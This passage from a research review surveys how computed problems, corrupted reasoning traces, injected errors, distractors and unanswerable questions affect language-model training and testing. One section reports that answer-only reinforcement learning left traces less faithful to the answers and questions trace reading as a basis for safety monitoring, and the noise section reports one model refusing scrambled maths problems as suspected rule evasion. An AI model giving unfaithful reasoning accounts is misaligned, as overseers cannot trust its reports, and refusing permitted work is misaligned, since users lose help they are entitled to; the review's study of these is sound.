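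The main models had about 380 million parameters, started from random values, and were each trained on 500,000 mazes. In the swapped condition, every maze kept its correct path but was paired with the A* trace of a different maze. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 50,000 mazes with traces in plain English.

The table gives the percentage of test mazes where the model's path reached the goal without crossing a wall. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops. Drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves, and random-wall mazes have walls scattered over the grid.

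| Model | Training mazes | Trace | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| New | Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New | Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| New | Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| New | Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
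| Qwen3-8B | Wilson | None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wilson | Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wilson | Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Among the new models, those trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones in nine of the ten comparisons. Their lead on random-wall mazes persisted when the team repeated the training from different starting values. A checker replayed the traces these models wrote and found none that were valid for the maze they were given. The models had learned to write an orderly search of some other maze and then give a correct path through the given one.

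Valmeekam and colleagues think that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them, perhaps because training on a mixture doesn't teach a model whether to rely on the trace.

Another possible reason for the gap is that correct traces are hard to write. About a third of responses from the models trained on correct traces contained a malformed trace, compared with 10% and 4% for the two models trained on swapped traces. A correct trace has to track one particular maze, often for thousands of tokens, and a mistake can ruin a path that depends on it, while a swapped trace only has to look like a search. The gap may therefore have more to do with a long, error-prone format than with the value of correct reasoning.

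The correct-trace models had not fully learned A* either. One solved 68% of mazes whose A* traces were within the range of lengths seen in training, but only 16% of mazes whose traces were about 500 to 1,000 tokens longer than the longest in training. Another solved only 5 of 100 trivial problems with no maze between the start and the goal.

The results for Qwen3-8B are less favorable to the paper's thesis. Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent with the others because swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training with no traces raised it to 99.7%, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five kinds of maze. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78.2% to 99.3% but lowered it on drunkard's-walk mazes. Where traces helped this model much, their content mattered. The team suspects that the model's pretraining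 data already included maze problems.

Some evidence from pretrained models conflicts with this. Kambhampati and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the maze team, describe fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models to answer questions in several steps. Training on incorrect steps paired with correct final answers gave better results than training on correct steps.

### Slips and errors that spread

A faulty solution usually addresses the right problem but goes wrong at one point. How much harm the error does depends on whether later steps use it. In the coin problem, the error in "Ana has 12 coins, so Cy has 6" is local, because the 6 comes from the correct value of 11. In "Ana has 12 coins, so Cy has 7", the answer is also wrong because it comes from the incorrect 12.

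Havrilla and Iyer tested both kinds. To create local slips, they let the program finish its calculation and then changed digits at random. The model still learned addition perfectly when every example was noisy and 70% of the digits were wrong, but it failed when 90% were wrong. How often the correct digit appears may explain the difference. If a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine, the correct digit still appears 30% of the time at 70% noise and each wrong one about 8%, so the correct digit remains the best prediction. At 90% noise, all ten digits are equally common, so no digit is a better prediction than any other.

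Training on answers alone was much more fragile, with accuracy falling steadily toward zero as the share of noisy examples rose. To make errors spread, Havrilla and Iyer changed values while the program was still calculating, so everything afterward followed from a wrong number. These errors did more damage than local ones, even at lower rates. Havrilla and Iyer advise developers to focus on removing examples that contain them.

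Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, studied errors that carry through to later steps in solutions to grade-school word problems, then tracked the model through reinforcement learning. They sorted 601 wrong solutions from a trial run into six types of error, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program then inserted these errors into correct GSM8K solutions and recalculated the later steps. They varied the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. Including the clean version, this produced 361 training sets for OLMo-2-1B.

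They counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. After SFT, accuracy was 43.6% with clean data and averaged 13.8% when every example was corrupted. They then trained each model with GRPO on the original problems and correct answers. Accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of the earlier corruption, and the worst model finished only 1.8 points below the one that started with clean solutions.

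SFT was still useful, since GRPO without it reached only 35.0%. SFT seems to have helped mostly by teaching the model the layout of a solution. In another condition, the SFT data were just eight three-line sums with wrong results, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO, that model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the model that started from thousands of clean solutions.

Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%. Training on wrong sums is unlikely to work better than training on correct ones, so the eight-point gap suggests a lot of chance variation. The advantage of short sums over full solutions is better supported, because nearly all the other sets of sums, of up to 256 examples, also beat the clean solutions. The recovery also depended on correct rewards, and the experiment does not show what would happen if the reference answers in the GRPO stage were wrong too.

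Other studies train on solutions that end in a wrong answer, which developers normally discard. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), training a base model on 50 such solutions elicited reasoning about as well as training it on 50 correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong answers can be better training data than human-written solutions, partly because the model-written ones are closer to what the trained model would write itself. Both papers point out that many of these solutions contain sound steps before they go wrong. The results are therefore a good reason not to discard a long solution just because its final answer is wrong, but only weak evidence that wrong steps are harmless.

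### Mistakes followed by corrections

A developer can also include mistakes on purpose and label them as mistakes, so that the model learns to recover from its own. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried this in pretraining. Their generator produces word problems in which some quantities depend on others. The numbers wrap around after 22, which keeps the arithmetic easy, so the hard part is choosing what to calculate next. Models' most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before they have all the values it depends on.

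The program inserts this mistake. In the coin problem, a solution might begin with Cy's number of coins, which depends on Ana's. Next comes a marker that means "go back", and the solution then continues correctly with Ana's number. At an error rate of 20%, each step has a one-in-five chance of such a false start.

The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations, and the table gives their accuracy on problems with 23 operations. All the models pretrained from scratch trained on the same number of tokens, so those with mistakes in their data trained on fewer problems.

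| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining without mistakes | 77.7 |
| Pretraining with mistakes, 20% rate | 91.6 |
| Pretraining with mistakes, 50% rate | 93.6 |
| Pretraining with "fake" mistakes, 20% rate | 91.0 |
| Pretraining without mistakes, then light fine-tuning with them | 63.3 to 79.3 |
| Pretraining without mistakes, then full training with them | 88.3 |

The trained model mostly avoided copying the mistakes. At a 20% rate, a correct step is still the more likely continuation at every point, and the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Excluding the mistakes from the loss, so that the model never learned to produce them, made little difference.

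The program makes fake mistakes without understanding the problem. It takes a quantity from later in the correct solution, inserts it too early and adds the marker. Some of these insertions are not mistakes, because the quantity could already have been calculated. The fake mistakes worked almost as well as real ones at a 20% rate, but at 50% they lowered accuracy to 61.1%.

Ye and colleagues also found that detecting a mistake is much easier than correcting it. With a small amount of extra training, a model pretrained only on correct solutions could detect these mistakes with 99% accuracy. When they used this detector to make the model redo faulty steps, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from about 78% to 80%.

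### Injected errors and the model's own

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea in fine-tuning and gained little. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. In 80% of the examples, every step was correct. The rest contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models were trained to write the admission and the correction but not the wrong step, which the loss excluded.

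Compared with training only on clean solutions, this improved multiplication by less than 5%. It improved Sudoku by about 10% for the Qwen and Llama models and not at all for Google's Gemma.

To find out why, the team cut solutions off just after the first error and let the model continue. The program had injected some of the errors, and the version of the model trained on clean solutions had made the others. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of the model-made ones. On multiplication, it recognized 100% and corrected 99% of the injected errors, compared with 78% and 40% of the model-made ones.

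For each model, the team collected 100 of its multiplication errors and had the program generate 10,000 candidate errors at the same point. The candidates included the exact error in at least 95% of cases, so poor imitation of real errors is not an adequate explanation. The injected errors differed from real ones in when they occurred. Suppose the correct step is 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 and the program replaces the result with 106,252. The model would probably have calculated 96,252 itself, so the injected number stands out. When the model makes the error on its own, the wrong number is the one it assigns the highest probability, and recalculating tends to produce it again. Models that recognized an error but failed to correct it usually repeated the wrong step.

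Wu and colleagues conclude that training has to target the errors a model makes in context, which reinforcement learning does automatically. That may be true for multiplication, but it cannot fully explain why the pretraining results differed, because Ye and colleagues also used a program that inserted errors at random, and their models improved a great deal.

The stage of training is a more likely reason. Ye and colleagues kept the problems and errors the same and changed only how the model learned from them. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, brought almost no improvement and sometimes did harm. Training all the parameters worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining. So the amount of training may matter more than whether it comes early or late. Wu and colleagues' runs were short, at 40,000 examples each.

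The tasks also differ in how easily the model can check a step. To notice a false start in a word problem, the model only has to check whether the solution has already given certain quantities, and it can then choose another one. To check a multiplication step, it more or less has to redo the step. Wu and colleagues also reasoned this way, adding Sudoku because a move is easier to check than to find. The larger gains on Sudoku fit this explanation, but the Qwen model's 8% recognition rate shows that a model may not make a check even when it is easy.

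A developer with computed data could collect a model's own errors, since a program can check each step and supply the correction. Wu and colleagues decided against this because sampling and checking new attempts would require much of the computation used in reinforcement learning, which they were trying to avoid.

### What a reader can learn from a trace

People also read traces to judge whether to trust an answer or to look for signs of unwanted behavior. A wrong step is a problem for these readers even if the answer is right.

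Training that rewards only answers can make the steps less reliable. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model's traces did not deteriorate, so the loss is not inevitable. But a check that found the random-wall model's traces mostly sound before GRPO would have been misleading afterward. Even before GRPO, in 7% to 8% of the correct-trace models' responses, the search followed the rules of A* but the final path was not the one it had found.

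Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which people saw a model's answers alone, with the trace, or with a summary of the trace, and could not check the answers themselves. Both traces and summaries increased trust whether the answer was right or wrong, so people accepted more wrong answers. In related work, long traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the best material for training smaller models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the solution, and they doubt that reading traces is a sound basis for safety monitoring.

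That advice suits mazes and equations, where a program can check the answer. It is less helpful for a medical question or a business decision, where the reader may have little besides the stated reasons to judge the answer by. The maze experiments deliberately separated the trace from the problem, so they show that a useful trace can be meaningless, but not that the traces of ordinary models usually are. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be meaningful and argue only that a reader cannot rely on them to be.

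Rahman and colleagues offer some evidence that sound steps are associated with better learning. Before and during RLVR, they had a language model judge whether each solution's steps logically supported its final answer, a property they call reasoning faithfulness. In mathematics, many of the Llama model's correct answers came with steps that did not support them. Its training reward rose faster than the Qwen models' did, but it improved less on new problems, which is another sign of memorization. In science, nearly all the models' steps supported their answers, so faithfulness could not distinguish the models, and the best predictor was how many different well-supported solutions a model produced.

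They also compared fine-tuning a Llama model on full traces before RLVR with fine-tuning it on only the final solutions to the same problems. Training on full traces made the model's later answers better supported. It also led to larger gains from RLVR when RLVR used only eight problems or rewarded the model's most common answer.

This does not contradict Misra and colleagues, because Rahman and colleagues compared traces with no traces, not correct traces with corrupted ones. A trace can also support its answer without being correct, as in "Ana has 12 coins, so Cy has 7". To learn whether faithfulness itself causes the better results, someone would have to fine-tune one model on traces that support their answers and another on equally long traces that do not, then give both models the same reinforcement learning.

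## Whether training on clean problems prepares a model for messy ones

The natural test problems in the transfer experiments were nearly all well posed. Real requests can contain irrelevant facts, scrambled formatting, ambiguous wording or missing information. In answering them, a model can also rely on a false result from a tool, which is a program it calls, such as a search engine or booking system.

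One kind of noise can lower a model's accuracy while another does not. *RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) tested the model QwQ 32B on puzzles from Indian civil service mock exams. Shuffling the clues lowered its accuracy on puzzles about family relationships from 42.5% to 35.8%, while adding an irrelevant sentence raised it to 45.2%. That rise is about four puzzles, so it may be luck. On seating puzzles, both changes lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

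### Irrelevant facts added by a program

A program can store the coin problem as a graph in which Ben's number determines Ana's and Ana's determines Cy's. To add a distractor, the program attaches a quantity that the answer does not depend on, such as "Dee has seven more coins than Cy". Dee then has 13 coins, but the question is still about Cy, so the answer is still 6.

Dee's coins are harder to ignore than the buttons in Ana's tin because the question is also about coins. *DAGGER* (2026) adds distractors like Dee's coins to word problems in Bangla because a model cannot filter them out by looking for an unrelated subject.

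In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether training on clean problems is enough. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. Some training sets were clean, and others had light, medium or hard distraction. For a two-step problem, light meant at most two distractors and hard meant at least five. A solution counted as correct only if every equation in it was right and used only quantities it had already defined. The table gives accuracy in percent.

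| Training problems | Clean test, up to 15 steps | Distractor test, up to 15 steps | Clean test, over 15 steps | Distractor test, over 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light distraction | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium distraction | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard distraction | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture of all three | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

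Training on clean problems prepared the model badly for messy ones, since distractors cut its accuracy by more than half. Training with hard distractors removed most of that loss and did not lower accuracy on clean problems. Training with light or medium distractors lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 15 points. The cause is unclear, but chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

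The test and training distractors came from the same generator and used the same sentence patterns. The model may therefore have learned to ignore this generator's distractors without getting better at ignoring the irrelevant parts of, say, an email.

Larger models without this training also lost accuracy. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19% as the number of distractors rose from one to 15, and GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. These figures use the same strict scoring of steps. The accuracy of the models' final answers fell less.

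A language model can also write the distractors. *FLAMES* (2025) has a model insert distracting facts into existing problems without changing the relevant information, and *Seirênes* (2026) uses self-play in which the distractions evolve during training. As with rendering, a model's wording is more varied than a template's but more likely to change the answer.

### Distracting context

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how noise affects existing models' performance. Developers trained these models on mixtures of data, so the results show how much difficulty noise still causes, but not how much of that difficulty comes from training on clean problems.

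*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, which adds distracting text to 11 existing tests. The text is a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", which is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble relevant material. The table gives some scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
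|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several passages) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench retail (customer service) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Hard negatives lowered scores only a little on the AIME but a great deal on MuSiQue. An AIME problem contains everything the solver needs, whereas answering a MuSiQue question requires other passages, and a model can mistake a hard negative for one of them. If some hard negatives contradict the real passages, they test resistance to false information as well as to irrelevant text. However, DeepSeek-R1-0528's AIME score fell from 76.0 to 41.4 with hard negatives.

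The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from an 8-billion-parameter model whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight, and this model's retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the model's score would have fallen by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Tools such as a calculator and a document search improved the models' results on clean inputs but made them worse on noisy ones, probably because the models relied on whatever the tools returned.

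### Scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes how AIME problems are presented but not their mathematics or answers. Its 13 alterations include reversing the order of the words, alternating lines from two problems and writing the text back and forth across a grid. A program can undo each alteration exactly, and the prompt explains the rule whenever the model needs it.

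Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. The refusals are a serious failure for users, but they are not evidence of weak reasoning.

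The average combines very different scores for different alterations. All the models did fairly well when the prompt replaced words with defined substitutes. When it alternated single characters from two problems, some open-weight models scored zero. This alteration breaks up the familiar tokens, which often span several letters. Scores also depended on the direction of the text. When it ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B scored 16%. Their scores fell to 65% and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns.

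Few users will send a problem in this form, although a badly scanned two-column page can mix lines in a similar way. The benchmark is best read as a stress test. It also requires long responses, and answers over the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong.

### Faulty tools and unclear users

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by using tools and talking to a user. The types of noise come from logs of real interactions. User noise includes vague or contradictory instructions and changes of topic. Tool noise includes failed calls, missing data and false results. A language model writes the noise, following instructions tuned to make a strong reference agent fail while keeping the task solvable.

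On τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Qwen3-Max's rates were 87%, 78% and 56%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. That holds on τ²-bench, but on VitaBench, another set of service tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 53% to 45% with either kind of noise.

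Ordinary computed problems do little to prepare a model for false tool results, because every statement in them is true. A model can solve them all while trusting everything it reads, but an agent with a faulty tool sometimes has to doubt a result, repeat a call or compare two sources. Generated problems could train this skill by simulating a tool that sometimes fails, since the generating program would know the true value.

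### Robustness and mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes robust to small changes once it has mastered a task. If so, the best way to prepare a model for messy problems might be to train it more on the task, whether the training problems are clean or messy.

One study tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with 24 versions of every question. The versions had the same meaning but differed in wording, worked examples, sampling settings or stray characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

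Accuracy and consistency are bound to be linked to some extent, because a model that is nearly always right is also nearly always consistent. But if a model were right 96% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 24 versions right for only about 38% of the questions (0.96²⁴). On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers for 81% to 94% of the reviews. So when a model could classify a review correctly, changes in presentation rarely changed its answer.

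A model's consistency depends on more than its mastery of the task. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models differed in accuracy by one point, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

The finding covers rewording and light changes of format. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues exclude strong adversarial attacks, changes of meaning and tool use from their conclusion, and they tested no closed models. The finding fits the small effect of word substitutions in the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, but not the collapse of strong open-weight models on scrambled characters. Those models may have failed because decoding the text is a separate task that they had not mastered.

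Results on other kinds of noise suggest that the exclusions matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 on the clean BBQ questions to 60.5 with hard negatives, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 93.0 to 33.7. In the agent tests, reasoning ability and robustness were only weakly related. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that larger models are worse at ignoring stray instructions in a text. Their skill at following instructions may be part of the reason.

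Mastering clean problems therefore seems to help a model handle noise that leaves the task essentially the same, but it helps less when the noise adds another task, such as deciding which source to believe or whether the question has an answer.

### A reward for finding the useful information

One remedy is to train on noisy inputs and reward the model for picking out what matters. Lee and colleagues built a training set in which questions come with or without a distractor and with or without a helpful hint. Their Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) works as follows:

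1. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the useful information between two tags.
2. A second model, the judge, compares this passage with the reference information.
3. The model earns a reward if they match, in addition to the usual reward for its final answer.

The table gives average scores on NoisyBench with hard negatives.

| Model | No training | SFT | RL, answer reward only | RL with RARE |
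|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE added about 2 points over ordinary reinforcement learning for each model. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues write that RARE also improves results on clean inputs, so some of the gain may come from better general problem solving.

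SFT on the noisy data made both Qwen models much worse on NoisyBench, which consists of tasks other than the training task. Yang and colleagues got large gains from training on worked solutions with distractors, but they tested on problems from the same generator as the training problems. This difference fits the earlier evidence that imitating solutions can work well on the training task and transfer badly to others.

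RARE uses a language model as the judge, so its reward is not computed. With generated problems, a program could replace the judge. In the coin problem with Dee, the answer depends on the sentences about Ben, Ana and Cy, and the generator can output that list. The prompt could tell the model to list the sentences the answer depends on, and the program could compare the two lists.

Yang and colleagues also used the graph to train a scoring model to recognize steps that used irrelevant facts or wrong arithmetic. The scoring model then guided a search over possible next steps, which raised accuracy on the longer distractor problems by 2.6 to 6.3 points, depending on the training data. For the model trained with hard distractors, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 24.2%.

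### Programs retold as stories

Adding distractors to a problem leaves the rest of its wording stiff. The stories in *The Imitation Game* change the wording more thoroughly, while a program still computes the answer. Each story starts from a competitive programming problem and a program that solves it. A language model reduces the problem to its mathematical core, then retells it using a passage from an educational website.

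One problem asks for the smallest and largest total cost when each type of item gets a different price. In the retelling, officials in a Texas county assign grants to butterfly species, and the total depends on how often each species appears in a survey. The solver has to recognize from the story that the most frequent species should get the smallest grant to minimize the total and the largest to maximize it.

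The stories give a model practice with natural wording, but little with heavy distraction and none with missing facts. The first prompt calls for background that the solver does not need, but a second pass removes much of it and shortens the text by about 35%. The story must also include every value needed to solve the problem.

The paper compares a Qwen3 model's accuracy on the stories with its accuracy on bare statements of the same problems. The model had not yet been trained on the stories. The rating is each problem's difficulty on Codeforces, the website the problems come from.

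| Difficulty rating | Bare statement (%) | Story (%) | Bare-statement responses with code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 55.1 | 48.6 | 20.2 |
| 1200–1599 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 34.9 |
| 1600–1999 | 30.6 | 41.4 | 38.1 |
| 2000 and above | 24.4 | 40.6 | 35.5 |

The stories lowered accuracy on easy problems, where the extra text was presumably only a distraction, and raised it on hard ones. The paper's explanation is that a bare statement looks like a programming contest problem, so the model tries to recall a program instead of working out the answer. Fewer than 1% of the responses to stories contained code.

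Recall is probably not the whole explanation. Across all difficulties, the model solved 34.4% of bare statements and 42.2% of stories. When it wrote no code for a bare statement, it was right 36.0% of the time, still 6.2 points below its score on stories.

Training on the stories also helped. Qwen3-4B averaged 62.5 on five general reasoning tests before reinforcement learning, 58.8 after training on the original Codeforces problems and 65.0 after training on the stories. These averages exclude the paper's own test, which comes from the same generator as the stories. However, the paper reports exactly the same scores for the original problems as for a rival method called TeaR, so it is unclear what the comparison model trained on. None of the five tests deliberately adds noise, so the gain is evidence that training on natural wording helps, but not that it makes the model more robust to noise.

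### When a needed fact is missing

If the generator deletes "Ben has 4 coins", the coin problem has no single answer. If Ben has n coins, Ana has 2n + 3 and Cy has 2n − 2, so Cy has 6 coins if n is 4 and 18 if n is 10. The correct answer becomes "cannot be determined". This label is as exact as the original 6, because the program can check that two values of n fit the text and give different answers.

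Deleting a fact does not always make a problem unanswerable. If the question asks how many more coins Ana has than Cy, the answer is 5 no matter how many Ben has. And if a distractor says that Dee has 13 coins, 7 more than Cy, a solver can still work out that Cy has 6. After every deletion, the generator therefore has to check whether the complete remaining text, including distractors, still answers the question.

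*TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) created unanswerable problems by arranging the facts in a tree and cutting a branch that the answer depends on. In the worst settings, GPT-4o gave an unfounded answer to 61% of these problems and o3-mini to 42%. Both models are now old, but the pattern of errors is informative. Unfounded answers were more common when the tree was deep and when the missing fact was near the middle of the chain, where most of the calculation still looks possible.

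A clean training set contains no problem for which "cannot be determined" is right, so a model never earns a reward for saying it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) calls the resulting tendency to make up answers the "hallucination tax." Adding unanswerable problems can help, but it can also teach the model to always abstain. Ouyang also generates answerable counterparts, so a developer can pair nearly identical problems that have different correct responses.

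*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) warns that SFT on the bare label "I don't know" would teach a model to abstain every time. Its comparison model therefore learned from reasoning that a teacher model wrote for 23,056 unanswerable problems. After further training on mathematics, this model still abstained much more often than the one trained with the paper's own method.

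Abstaining by itself is also not very helpful. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to decline and then name the missing fact or ask for it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) lists three possible responses in its title. For the coin problem, the conditional response would be "If Ben has n coins, Cy has 2n − 2", which an algebra system could check.

A program can also check the questions a model asks. *QuestBench* (2025) uses problems that can be solved once the value of one more variable is known, and the model has to choose which variable to ask about. In the coin problem, either Ben's number or Ana's would be enough, but the number of buttons in Ana's tin would not.

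Training on problems with missing facts need not harm ordinary reasoning. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested two models on 450 hard, answerable mathematics problems before and after such training. Their pass@8 rose slightly and responses became shorter. The "gap" in the title is between noticing that information is missing and declining to answer. The paper does not present plain reinforcement learning as enough to close it.

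### What a program can label and what needs judgment

A generator can label the noise it adds if its own rules determine how that noise affects the answer. Other ambiguities depend on what a reader knows or wants.

| Problem with the text | Example | Who can decide the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing number | The text never mentions how many coins Ben has | A program |
| Contradiction | Ben has 4 coins in one sentence and 5 in another | A program |
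| Two grammatical readings | "Twice as many as Ben plus three" | A program, if its author has listed both readings |
| Vague quantity | "About twice as many as Ben" | A person, who decides whether an estimate will do |
| Reliance on common knowledge | "Ben has a coin for every day of the week" | A person, who decides what a solver should know |
| Unclear purpose | "Does Cy have enough coins?" | A person, who may have to ask what they are for |

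The boundary depends partly on what the program's author anticipated. Suppose the text says only that Ben has fewer than two coins. Nobody can have a negative number of coins, so Ben must have exactly one, which gives Ana five and Cy none. But a program would label the problem unanswerable if its author hadn't thought to rule out negative numbers.

Existing collections of unanswerable problems mix the two kinds. Synthetic Unanswerable Math, the dataset in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, has five categories: deleted information, ambiguous information, unrealistic conditions, unrelated objects and deleted questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) calls these criteria objectively defined. That is reasonable for deleted questions, but judging whether a condition is unrealistic requires knowledge of the world, and an ambiguous range may still allow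 a useful answer.

Human-written problems are harder to label because they come without a graph. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) studies puzzles in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. When the paper removes an example, it has to estimate from the surface of the text whether the puzzle is still solvable, since a word or ending from that example may also appear in the remaining ones. It contrasts this with Ouyang's problems, where the structure shows whether a problem is solvable.

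Similarly, a program can label only some of the user noise in *AgentNoiseBench*. If the program inserts a contradiction or a redundant sentence, it can label what it inserted. But when a real customer changes the subject, someone has to judge whether the first request still stands. A developer could write a rule such as "always finish the first request", and a program could apply it perfectly, but the rule would be wrong for a customer who has changed their mind.

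## Testing reasoning with computed and with human-written problems

A developer also has to choose between computed and human-written problems when testing a model. The transfer experiments mostly used human-written problems, such as olympiad problems and HotpotQA questions. The RandomCalculation experiment used program-generated arithmetic expressions to rule out memorized answers.

### Fresh problems, exact difficulty and many versions

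A program can generate test problems after a model has finished training, so the model cannot have seen them. Kabra and colleagues note that existing benchmarks increasingly leak into training data. They also object that natural problems mix skills, such as arithmetic and linking facts, that a generator can test separately. Their PhantomWiki questions range in difficulty from 1 to 9, and a question of difficulty 5 requires exactly five documents. They left out "How many" questions because those would also have tested counting.

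A generator can also produce many versions of one problem. Suppose a model solves the coin problem when Ben has 4 coins but fails with half of the other possible numbers. It would still get full marks on a test with only the original version.

More versions make a score more precise, but only up to a point, as *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) shows for tests built from templates. Suppose a test has k templates with n versions of each, and q is the model's chance of solving a random version of a given template. The variance of its average score is then

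[variance of q across templates + average of q(1 − q)/n] / k

A larger n shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With 100 templates and 20 versions of each, the standard error was 2.29 points, compared with about 3.3 for the 100 original problems alone. Halving the 2.29 would require writing about 300 more templates, for a total of about 400. Ranking models takes fewer, since ten templates put them in nearly the same order as all 100.

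### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables, gave every number a range, and added conditions to keep the answer a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each problem and checked ten per template by hand. After testing 25 models, they rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

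They also made harder problems by adding clauses. In the GSM-NoOp set, the added clause seems relevant but does not affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

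| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Twenty-two of the 25 models scored lower than on the original problems when only the names and numbers were changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesized that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

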